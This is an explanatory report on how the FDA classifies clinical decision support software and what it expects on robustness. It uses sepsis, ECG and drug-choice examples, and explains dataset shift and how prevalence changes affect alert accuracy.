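# Robustness of clinical decision support software: what the FDA expects, and where sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding could fit

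## What clinical decision support software is and when the FDA reviews it

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives a clinician patient-specific information, a risk estimate or a recommendation to inform a decision about care. It ranges from a pop-up that warns a doctor of a patient's penicillin allergy to a neural network that estimates from a heart tracing whether the heart pumps too weakly. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some of this software as medical devices and does not review the rest. Since 2021 the agency has also said that such algorithms should withstand changes in clinical inputs and conditions, a property it calls robustness. That expectation applies most strongly to products that are legally devices, so this section first uses three typical products to show which software qualifies.

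The first is a sepsis risk score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a delay of hours in treating it matters. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results from a hospital patient's record, calculates the probability that the patient has sepsis or will soon develop it, and alerts a nurse when the probability passes a threshold.

The second analyses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity taken through electrodes on the skin. It flags patients who may have an undiagnosed heart condition so that a doctor can order further tests.

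The third recommends one of two drugs that the FDA has approved for the patient's condition. The software compares the patient with thousands of earlier patients, some of whom took one drug and some the other, and recommends the drug with the better predicted result.

This last tool raises a difficulty that the other two mostly avoid, because doctors chose the earlier patients' drugs instead of assigning them at random. If the doctors sometimes had unrecorded reasons that also affected how the patients fared, the comparison between the drugs may be wrong even if the software performs consistently. Testing how an algorithm responds to changes in its inputs therefore doesn't show whether a conclusion would hold after accounting for a factor that nobody measured.

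### The four criteria of the Cures Act

Congress drew the present line in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. Section 3060(a) takes certain software out of the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria, all of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for industry and the agency's own staff, gives the current reading:

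1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as ECG electrodes and their electronics.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
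4. Its purpose is to let that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that advises patients or their carers fails Criterion 3 and remains a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

The heart-disease flag clearly fails Criterion 1 because it analyses an ECG waveform, which is a pattern. Any software that analyses such a waveform fails, whatever its output looks like. The FDA gives the example of software that reads five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor, which it counts as a device even though the software only suggests a possible irregularity and follow-up testing. However, a report in which a clinician has already written that the trace shows atrial fibrillation is medical information, and software can analyse that statement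 without failing Criterion 1.

The sepsis score is also a device, but for a different reason. A single laboratory result counts as medical information, and routine vital signs from separate encounters do not usually make a pattern. But the FDA sees a continuum between one reading and continuous monitoring, and it treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern even when the software takes them from the patient's record. A sepsis score that used only occasional results might pass Criteria 1 and 2, but it would still fail because of its output. The FDA considers software a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm or alert. Such an alert is a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. A clinician with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation,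 and urgency also worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

### The January 2026 revision and the two-drug tool

The two-drug tool is harder to classify, and its regulatory position changed in January 2026. The FDA issued final guidance on the four criteria in September 2022. It replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compared the two versions criterion by criterion and judged the changes to Criterion 3 the most significant.

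| Criterion | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Images, signals, patterns | A continuum runs from a single sample to continuous sampling | The same, with a clarification that routine vital signs from separate encounters generally do not form a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Information that clinicians normally exchange in a clinical conversation | Common use in conversation no longer settles the matter; accepted sources can establish relevance |
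| 3. Recommendations | A single selected output, or a risk score for a specific disease, makes the software a device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate; the sentence on risk scores is gone |
| 4. Independent review | Extensive disclosure of inputs, algorithm and validation | Largely the same topics, in detail that suits the user; automation bias now comes under this criterion |

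The FDA still holds that software with a specific output or directive fails Criterion 3, which makes it a device. But the agency now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The law firm Cooley writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software with a singular recommendation can now count as non-device CDS. The guidance does not go that far, and the difference matters in practice because, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees the need.

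Whether the FDA regulates a risk score depends largely on the score's inputs and time horizon. The agency exercises enforcement discretion for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It intends to regulate the product if the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance or shortens the horizon to the next 24 hours. It also exercises discretion for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, but not for software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear where the line falls between such cases, but a sepsis score with a horizon of hours is on the regulated side wherever it falls.

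The two-drug tool could fall inside or outside FDA review, depending on what it shows the doctor. If it ranks both drugs and shows why, it offers a prioritised list, which the FDA accepts under Criterion 3, and the outcome then depends on Criterion 4. If it names one drug, it needs enforcement discretion, which is available only when that drug is the one clinically appropriate option. But the tool has a market because a doctor could reasonably prescribe either drug for many patients, so a strict reading of the condition would exclude it. One of the FDA's examples seems less strict. In it, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, although a doctor could often defend more than one choice. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not told developers how to judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

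A second doubt about this tool concerns its sources. The FDA repeatedly asks that recommendations rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. A difference between two drugs that a company's model found in health records may not count as one, and Covington lists the treatment of novel data and proprietary algorithms among the questions the agency left open.

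### What the clinician should be told

Software that falls outside the device definition reaches the clinic without an FDA review of its evidence. The clinician instead gets a description, and under Criterion 4 the FDA recommends in some detail what the description should include.

The software or its labelling should state the purpose, the intended user and the intended patients. It should list the required inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what data quality they need. It should also summarise the method, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. The developer should describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether they represent their own patients (the FDA mentions subgroups, disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity) and whether the development and validation datasets were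 independent. The software or labelling should also report the results of validation studies and any limitations, such as patient groups in which the algorithm is untested or its performance varies widely. For each patient, the output should show what is known and unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, gives an idea of how strictly the agency applies this. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports summary performance, and the use is not urgent. The FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician cannot see which inputs it considers, whether the validation data were independent, how cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or which variables drove the recommendation.

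Two examples are closer to the two-drug tool. Software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by outcomes in a database of clinical studies is not a device, provided that the clinician gets the full study reports, an explanation of how the developer selected the studies, and a short summary of each study's strength, including whether it was randomised and what the comparison arm was. Software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device, because the clinician gets neither the full reports nor an indication of which studies best match the patient. The two products could run on the same algorithm, but they are classified differently because of what they disclose. Disclosure is a limited safeguard, because a clinician who reads that the evidence was not randomised learns that hidden differences between the patients are possible, but not how large they would have to be to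 reverse the ranking.

### Routes to market, and which rules bind

A manufacturer must send the FDA a marketing submission if its software is a device and neither an exemption nor enforcement discretion applies. There are three main kinds of submission.

In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new questions of safety and effectiveness. Many 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial.

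A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no suitable predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later manufacturers can use the first product as a predicate for their own 510(k)s.

Premarket approval is the FDA's review process for devices in Class III, the highest of three risk classes. The manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical data, and cannot rely on equivalence to another product.

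When the FDA puts a device type in Class II, the middle tier, it can attach special controls. These are binding requirements, written into the type's classification, that every device of the type must meet. In September, Blankenship (2026) reported in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the agency had placed this type of software in Class II and set rules for later products of the same type.

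The FDA states in its guidance documents that they bind neither the agency nor the public, that "should" means recommended but not required, and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The disclosure list under Criterion 4 is therefore a recommendation, though the criterion itself is law. Draft guidance carries even less weight because it is not the agency's final position. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (the lifecycle draft guidance) is still at this stage. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

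On January 7, 2026, a day after revising the CDS guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD): Clinical Evaluation*, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Under the 2017 guidance, developers were to show that the software's output has a valid link to the clinical condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. The withdrawal repealed no binding requirement, but it left developers without the FDA's general account of what clinical evidence for software looks like. The CDS guidance of January 29 still lists the withdrawn document among the agency's existing policies, with a link to the international regulators' forum that wrote it.

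### Too much regulation, or too little

The 2022 guidance drew complaints that the FDA had gone beyond the statute. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw it, claiming that the guidance broke federal law and would hurt patients by discouraging innovation (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The coalition includes developers, clinical societies, patient groups, providers and payers (Healthcare IT News, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). It wanted the FDA to accept that exempt software may recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency does not automatically make software a device. Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition that summer (McCarty, 2023, *FDA’s guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). In April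 2024 Senator Bill Cassidy objected in a letter that the guidance threatened to undermine the effective use of decision support tools (Senate HELP Committee, 2024).

The textual argument has some weight. None of the four criteria mentions urgency, and the FDA had used the plural "recommendations" in Criterion 3 to justify requiring a list of options. Many thought this requirement went beyond what Congress intended. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* similarly argued that the agency may have added requirements to Criterion 2 that the statute lacks by insisting on well-understood and accepted information.

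In its 2026 revision, the FDA moved time pressure and automation bias to Criterion 4. Sheppard Mullin incorrectly describes this as removing them from the analysis. The argument about urgency is easier to make under Criterion 4, because a clinician with no time to review the basis of a recommendation cannot review it independently. Sepsis alerts remain devices, as they were before the revision. Cooley objects that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute.

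Since January 2026, the more prominent complaint has been that the FDA reviews too little. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) argues that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without vetting, though they probably needed FDA sign-off before. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency was often too conservative in overseeing low-risk software, but they also warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

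*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, implies that the exemption should not cover generative models at all. It argues that a language model's recommendation is really based on a sequence of probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and that the explanation on the screen is just more output from the same model. If that is right, much of the software that worries Goodman and Morgan is still a device. That status would matter only if the FDA acted on it, and in *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues describe light enforcement by the agency and hospitals that have not changed their practices despite knowing that some of their software falls under FDA oversight. They propose public disclosure of CDS software, among other remedies.

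The revision's effect on how much software escapes review is easy to overstate. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, and the FDA never oversaw a good deal of clinical AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) notes that models hospitals build for themselves and generative assistants frequently fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. Requiring more review would also have drawbacks. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, stresses what these tools could do for the more than 40 million rural Americans who live in areas short of primary care. It credits Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the revision and has since resigned, with seeming to understand part of the problem. The FDA is still gathering views on generative AI that meets the device definition. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess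 the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Of the three running examples, the sepsis score and the heart-disease flag were devices before January 2026 and still are. Only the two-drug tool might now reach clinicians without a marketing submission, and it is also the only one whose evidence depends on a non-randomised comparison.

### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

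People who build, test and review these products use "sensitivity" to mean three different things, which is most confusing when two of the meanings appear in the same file.

Clinicians use "sensitivity" to mean the share of people with a condition whom a test identifies. If 100 patients have sepsis and the score flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. We call this the true-positive rate below.

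Engineers often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. For example, they might raise the recorded heart rate by ten beats a minute, or delete a laboratory result, and record how much the predicted sepsis risk changes. In the rest of this report, this is called an input perturbation test, even when a source uses another name.

From here on, "sensitivity analysis" has only the meaning used by statisticians who work with non-randomised data, which is an analysis of how far a conclusion would change if an assumption behind it were false. Suppose that patients in the records did better on the first drug than on the second. The assumption is that this difference is not explained by an unmeasured confounder, a factor missing from the data that influenced both which drug a patient got and how the patient fared. The analysis shows how strong such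 a factor would have to be to account for the first drug's entire advantage.

A good result on one of these measures is not evidence of a good result on another. For example, the two-drug tool might give the same recommendation under every reasonable change to a patient's inputs, even though a fairly weak unmeasured confounder could overturn the comparison that all its recommendations are based on.

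## What the FDA means by robustness and resilience

Four FDA documents address robustness: a 2021 action plan, a set of machine learning principles, the lifecycle draft guidance and a 2026 discussion paper. None of them is binding. Only the lifecycle draft guidance recommends that manufacturers include a robustness assessment in their marketing submissions, and it doesn't specify most of the details.

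### A research commitment in 2021

The phrase "robustness and resilience" comes from the FDA's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021). Each of the plan's five parts responds to comments on a 2019 discussion paper. Commenters wanted better methods for evaluating bias and robustness, and in Part 4 the agency said it would support research to develop them, including methods for judging whether algorithms can "withstand changing clinical inputs and conditions".

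In Part 4, the FDA made a commitment about its own work on methods. Part 1 of the same plan, by contrast, was intended to guide manufacturers, and in it the FDA committed to publishing draft guidance on planned changes to algorithms, with a target of 2021. Part 4 includes no planned guidance, date or test for companies to run, so a manufacturer could have ignored it without breaking a rule or departing from a recommendation.

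The FDA does not clearly give "resilience" a separate meaning. Engineers often use the word for recovery after a failure and "robustness" for not failing in the first place, but the FDA applied one verb, "withstand", to both. The FDA kept using "robustness", while "resilience" occurs only once in Part 4 and is missing from both versions of the machine learning principles and from the robustness sentence of the lifecycle draft guidance.

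It is clearer why the FDA pairs robustness with bias. Algorithms learn from historical data, and the FDA points out that health care has varied with race, ethnicity and socio-economic status, so an algorithm can learn those differences. It can also learn practices specific to one hospital or decade, and then perform worse elsewhere or later. The FDA's list of articles discussing its 2019 proposals includes one by Subbaswamy and colleagues on dataset shift, a difference between the data an algorithm was developed on and the data it is used on.

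The FDA had already begun the research with the University of California San Francisco, Stanford and Johns Hopkins when the plan came out. It also has its own programme on bias. The FDA's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* describes methods for measuring bias and performance in subpopulations as a major gap, and calls the problem closely related to robustness, where the aim is to preserve a model's performance. The more recent *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) sorts the ways of evaluating generative AI into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model, and discusses how each trades rigour against practicality and scale. The paper is useful groundwork, but it covers evaluation in general and doesn't specify how robust a manufacturer's product has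 to be.

### The machine learning principles

In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, jointly published ten guiding principles (MHRA, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, 2021). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which all three belong, issued its own version in January 2025 (IMDRF, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, 2025). Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the two sets practically identical. The topics are practically the same, but some of the small changes in wording are relevant to robustness.

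Both versions mention the robustness of a model once, in Principle 5. This principle is about the reference standard, the best available account of each patient's true condition, against which a developer scores the software. For the heart-disease flag, it might be a cardiologist's diagnosis from an ultrasound scan. Under Principle 5, developers should use accepted reference data that "promote and demonstrate model robustness and generalisability" where such data exist. A developer could follow this advice about choosing data without testing what happens when an input changes.

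Two other principles are closer to the 2021 wording. Under Principle 6, developers consider uncertainty and variability in the device's inputs, outputs and clinical conditions of use when they choose and design a model. Under Principle 8, they test the device in clinically relevant conditions, accounting for the clinical environment, important subgroups and measurement inputs.

Testing under the conditions that are relevant today can miss conditions that arise later. The IMDRF version addresses this more fully than its predecessor. Principle 3 now covers the environment of use as well as the patients, mentions dataset drift, and includes a recommendation that developers identify where a model may underperform, "including over time". Principle 4 now ties the extent of external validation to risk.

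Principle 8 also lists "potential confounding factors", in both versions. Because the principle is about testing the device's performance, the phrase most naturally means factors that distort the test. For example, if most of the ECGs from sick patients came from one brand of machine, the software could score well by recognising the brand. The principles do not address the unmeasured confounding behind the two-drug tool, which is a different problem.

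The IMDRF describes its principles as a "call to action" to standards organisations and regulators, and has since begun to develop them in more detail. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) covers the whole life of a product, with appendices that link the principles to life cycle stages and give examples of common evaluation metrics.

### The robustness sentence in the lifecycle draft guidance

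The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks manufacturers to assess robustness, which had previously been a topic on the agency's own research agenda. In the validation section, the agency says that validation assesses the model on independent datasets. It adds that the submission should include an assessment of the model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", "as appropriate, based on risk associated with these changes".

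In the draft, the FDA defines "model" as the mathematical construct that generates a prediction from new data, and uses "AI-enabled device" for the whole product. The difference could matter for the heart-disease flag, whose software might include a quality check that rejects a noisy trace and prompts the nurse to record another. The device could then be robust to noise even if the model isn't, because no noisy trace reaches the model. The device could also fail despite a robust model, if the step that prepares the trace can't handle a new file format. Since the same section describes validation as showing that the device works safely and effectively in its users' hands, a manufacturer would be unwise to test only the model.

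The draft doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable" where it uses the phrase, but other passages suggest what it covers. For monitoring after sale, the FDA lists possible causes of worse performance: changes in patient demographics or disease prevalence, shifts in input data, corrupted data (missing values, duplicate records, mismatched data types) and changes in who the users are or how they behave. For subgroup analysis, it lists the clinical site, the acquisition equipment down to the brand of camera, the device's configuration and, when relevant, the user's skill. A manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that a change on these lists was unforeseeable.

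The lists leave room for dispute. The maker of a sepsis score should expect hospitals to replace their laboratory analysers eventually. It should also expect disease patterns to change, which the FDA mentions as a cause of changed performance. But it could hardly predict how a particular new virus will alter heart rates and white cell counts. The FDA accepts that testing before sale may not completely control such risks, so it wants monitoring afterwards.

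The terms "input data" and "conditions of use" cover two kinds of change that need different tests. Some changes are visible in the inputs. If nurses measure blood pressure every hour in intensive care but every six hours on a general ward, a sepsis score moved from intensive care to the ward receives sparser data. A developer can simulate this by deleting readings in an input perturbation test.

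Other changes alter the relationship between the inputs and the outcome while the inputs stay the same. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics much earlier, patients arrive with the same temperatures and heart rates as before, but fewer of them develop sepsis, so the score now overstates their risk. Testing the score on altered inputs would not reveal this. The developer needs outcomes from patients treated under the new practice, or at least a defensible assumption about those outcomes. The FDA's wording plainly includes such changes, since a treatment protocol is a condition of use, but a manufacturer that reads "robustness" as an engineer would might test only changes to the inputs.

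### Who judges the risk, and what the sentence leaves out

In the robustness sentence, the FDA makes the assessment depend on risk but doesn't say who judges that risk. In practice, the manufacturer judges it first, when deciding which tests to submit, and the FDA's reviewers can then disagree. The FDA says it intends to decide what testing a submission needs based on risk, and it encourages manufacturers to discuss their plans beforehand through its Q-Submission Program, a formal channel for feedback. For an unusual product, that is probably the only way to learn before filing what testing the agency will consider sufficient.

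Whether a change needs a test depends on the risk of that change rather than the risk of the device as a whole, so a harmless change to a high-risk device might not need one. This is sensible but slightly circular, because the manufacturer can't tell how much harm a missing laboratory result could do without knowing how the sepsis score reacts to it, which is what the assessment is supposed to find out. One way around this is to start from the clinical consequences. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so any common change that could plausibly cause missed cases is worth testing, whatever result the developer expects.

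The sentence gives no threshold or method. It leaves out how far performance may fall before a model stops being robust, how many changes to try, whether to try them together, and what should follow from a bad result. The FDA is more specific elsewhere in the same draft. For cybersecurity, it names two tests as a minimum, one of which is feeding the software malformed inputs. For representative data, it suggests a specific number of clinical sites.

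A decent argument for leaving the threshold open is that products differ in what counts as acceptable performance after a change. A sepsis score can still rank patients correctly after a change but overstate everyone's risk by half. This matters little if doctors use only the ranking, to decide whom to see first, but it causes many false alarms if the software raises an alert whenever the probability passes a fixed cutoff. For software that gives a prognosis, the draft reflects these differences by listing discrimination analysis and calibration analysis separately, and a single permitted percentage drop would suit neither. Discrimination analysis shows how well the score separates patients who will have the outcome from those who won't, while calibration analysis compares predicted with observed risk.

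That argument doesn't justify the lack of a procedure. A manufacturer that chooses the changes, the measure and the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any model look robust. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers set the success criteria for a clinical study's main outcomes in advance and justify them clinically. It could extend this recommendation to the robustness assessment by adding one sentence to its guidance, without setting a universal threshold.

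The draft also uses "robustness" in another sense in its cybersecurity section. There the FDA suggests adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately manipulated inputs, as a way "to enhance model robustness" against an attacker. An attacker looks for a small change to the input that flips the output, whereas a new ECG machine changes every trace in the same way, regardless of the effect on the output. A model can handle one kind of change but not the other. The validation sentence, which covers foreseeable changes in data and use, is mainly about changes like the new machine's, as is the rest of this report.

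The guidance was not yet final when the agency published its fiscal 2027 priorities on October 1, 2026. According to Taylor, it was one of seven on the top list for completion. The agency gave itself twelve months to complete the list and invited feedback on it until November 30. The final guidance could appear as late as autumn 2027, and it would still only be a recommendation.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

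Generative AI makes it harder to define a changed input. A developer can list the ways in which the inputs to a sepsis score might change, because the score accepts a fixed set of numbers, but a chatbot that asks about symptoms accepts any sentence. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, warns that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, as quoted in DHInsights.

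The paper has even less authority than a draft guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy, conveys no expectations about evidence in future submissions, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. It is still a sign of where the FDA's thinking is going. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and draft advice on generative AI is on the same fiscal 2027 list as the lifecycle guidance.

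The paper begins by classifying risk on two axes: how independently the software acts, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the four levels of independence: information that directs no action, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A risk score for a future cardiovascular event is at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is at the second.

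Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples showing that the two axes can vary independently. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, and it had argued for several of the ideas in the FDA's paper beforehand.) Software that only gives information is low-risk when it advises putting hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, but high-risk when it advises whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The agency would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as harm.

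This grid gives the manufacturer and the reviewer a common scale for risk, which resolves part of what the lifecycle draft leaves open. However, the scale applies to what a function does, whereas the robustness sentence refers to the risk of particular changes. A manufacturer could agree with the FDA about its product's position on the grid and still disagree about whether a misspelled drug name is a change worth testing.

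There are ten benchmark elements in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and, for software that carries out tasks in several steps, agentic competencies. The manufacturer would choose among them based on the software's intended use and risk. The two that matter most here are both in the generalisability group.

Element R.1 covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility. According to Innolitics, the paper describes four kinds of probe:

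- Repeated runs. The tester submits the same case many times. Generative models usually pick their words partly at random, so the advice itself can vary.
- Paraphrases. "My chest has hurt since breakfast" and "chest pain, onset this morning" should lead to the same advice.
- Order of inputs. A patient may mention a blood thinner before or after the headache, and the order shouldn't change what the software recommends.
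- Long conversations. A penicillin allergy from the second message should still count in the fortieth.

The first probe leaves the input unchanged, so strictly speaking it measures repeatability. The other three change the form of the information but not its clinical content. This makes them easier to score than most robustness tests, because the right answer stays the same and any important difference in the output is a fault. It also makes them narrower than the 2025 sentence on robustness, since they don't cover a new laboratory analyser, a different mix of patients or a revised treatment protocol.

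Other elements cover some of these topics. R.2, on subgroups, covers performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. An element on quantitative analysis includes implausible values and unit conversions, such as a weight in pounds entered as kilograms. The paper puts adversarial prompts under safety, which separates attacks from ordinary variation more clearly than the lifecycle draft does.

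The paper is more definite than the draft in two other ways. It calls for testing the finished device as users will encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone", which removes the ambiguity about the word "model". Manufacturers would also set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance and use judges who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. If the FDA included both ideas in the final lifecycle guidance, ordinary sepsis scores and ECG software would benefit as much as chatbots.

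The FDA had more than 500 comments by the deadline of October 19, 2026 or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, which describes the advice as competing. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a concept but wants the agency to refine them and use them to inform risk management and expectations about evidence. It also asks that "device" exclude software outside the statutory definition. In a statement on its policy towards generative AI, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight too. Support for scaling the evidence to the risk doesn't settle how much variation between two paraphrases is too much, a question a manufacturer would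 face under R.1.

### Robustness and its neighbours

R.1 puts three properties under one heading, and the older texts often mention robustness together with generalisability or bias. A manufacturer can show that its software has one of these properties even if the software lacks another. The table illustrates this with invented results for the heart-disease flag.

| Property | What it describes | A case where it and robustness come apart |
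|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the output is right on a given set of test cases | The flag finds 92 of 100 patients with disease on clean traces, but 65 of 100 on noisy ones: accurate on the clean test set, not robust |
| Repeatability | Whether the same input under the same conditions gives the same output again | The same recording always gives the same result, but a slightly misplaced electrode reverses it: repeatable, not robust |
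| Generalisability | Whether performance carries over to patients and sites outside the development data | The flag does equally well at 20 new hospitals, then worse at all of them when they replace their ECG machines: it generalised, but was not robust |
| Fairness | Whether performance is similar across groups of patients | The flag finds 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women with disease, on every machine and at every noise level: robust, not fair |

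Accuracy and robustness can conflict. The FDA warns in the lifecycle draft that adversarial training may make a model less accurate, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. The same trade-off can arise with ordinary noise. A developer might have to choose between the model in the first row and another that finds 86 patients on clean traces and 84 on noisy ones. The second model is better for a busy clinic with old equipment, even though it finds fewer patients on clean traces.

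Repeatability is the easiest of the four to confuse with robustness, because both are forms of consistency. Conventional software is often trivially repeatable, since the same file produces the same number. Testing repeatability becomes informative when the test includes the measurement itself, such as when a nurse records the same patient's ECG twice. The FDA values such studies because they help it quantify the uncertainty of an output, but even a good result doesn't show how the software performs when conditions change.

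The line between generalisability and robustness is the least clear, because moving software to a new hospital tests its generalisability and also changes its conditions of use. In practice, a developer studies generalisability by testing the software on patients from other places, without necessarily knowing how those places differ, whereas to study robustness the developer picks a specific change, such as noise or a missing value, and measures its effect. Good results at many hospitals suggest that the software can handle the differences that exist among them today, but they are weak evidence about a change that has not yet occurred at any of them.

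The same flaw can make a model both unfair and less robust. The FDA notes that a model may learn features that are specific to the study data and unrelated to the disease, especially when patients from different groups tend to come from different sites. Suppose that most of the women in the training data came from a clinic with an old ECG machine, and that few of them had heart disease. The model may learn to treat the old machine's signal as a sign of health. It will then unfairly miss disease in women at that clinic, and its results will change when the clinic buys a new machine, so it isn't robust either. An overall accuracy figure could hide both problems. A subgroup analysis by sex would show the missed diagnoses but not explain them, and a comparison between the machines would point to the cause.

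## How robustness to changed inputs and conditions is tested

Developers test robustness by comparing software's performance with and without some change, so they first have to decide which changes to consider. Statisticians sort these changes using three quantities, where X is the inputs that the software reads, such as heart rate and white cell count, and Y is the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(Y given X) is the risk for a patient with particular inputs. Dataset shift can affect any of these. Problems can also arise in the data pipeline, the chain of systems that carries a measurement from the patient to the software.

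| What changes | What stays the same | A clinical case |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, P(X) | P(Y given X) | A heart-disease flag developed on patients in their sixties moves to a clinic for young athletes |
| Prevalence, P(Y) | P(X given Y): patients with sepsis look the same as before, and so do patients without it | A sepsis score moves from a referral centre to a hospital that mostly treats minor injuries |
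| The relation P(Y given X) | Often P(X) | A hospital starts giving preventive antibiotics before more operations, so an antibiotic order no longer suggests an infection |
| The data pipeline | The patients and their true measurements | A laboratory starts to report lactate in different units |

### How each change does harm

A change in P(X) does no harm if a model estimates risk correctly for every kind of patient, but real models are less reliable for patients who were rare in the development data. For example, athletes often have slow heartbeats and tall ECG waves that are normal for them, but in the data used to develop the heart-disease flag, such traces may have come mainly from people with disease. Whether only P(X) has changed also depends on the software's inputs. If age is an input, a shift to younger patients changes only P(X). If it isn't, the same trace now indicates a lower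 risk than it did in the development data, so P(Y given X) has changed as well.

When a condition is rarer, an alert is less likely to be correct, even if the software's true-positive rate and specificity stay the same. Suppose a sepsis score flags 80% of patients with sepsis (its true-positive rate) and leaves 90% of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, the score flags 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 80 out of 170, or about 47%. At a prevalence of 2%, the score flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it. The positive predictive value falls to 16 out of 114, or about 14%, and nurses answer about six false alarms for every real one.

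A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct for this without retraining the model by multiplying each patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Here the overall odds fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 49, a ratio of about 0.18, so a risk of 47% becomes 14%. The correction works only if patients with sepsis look the same in both places. A hospital with less sepsis may also see milder cases, which are harder to detect.

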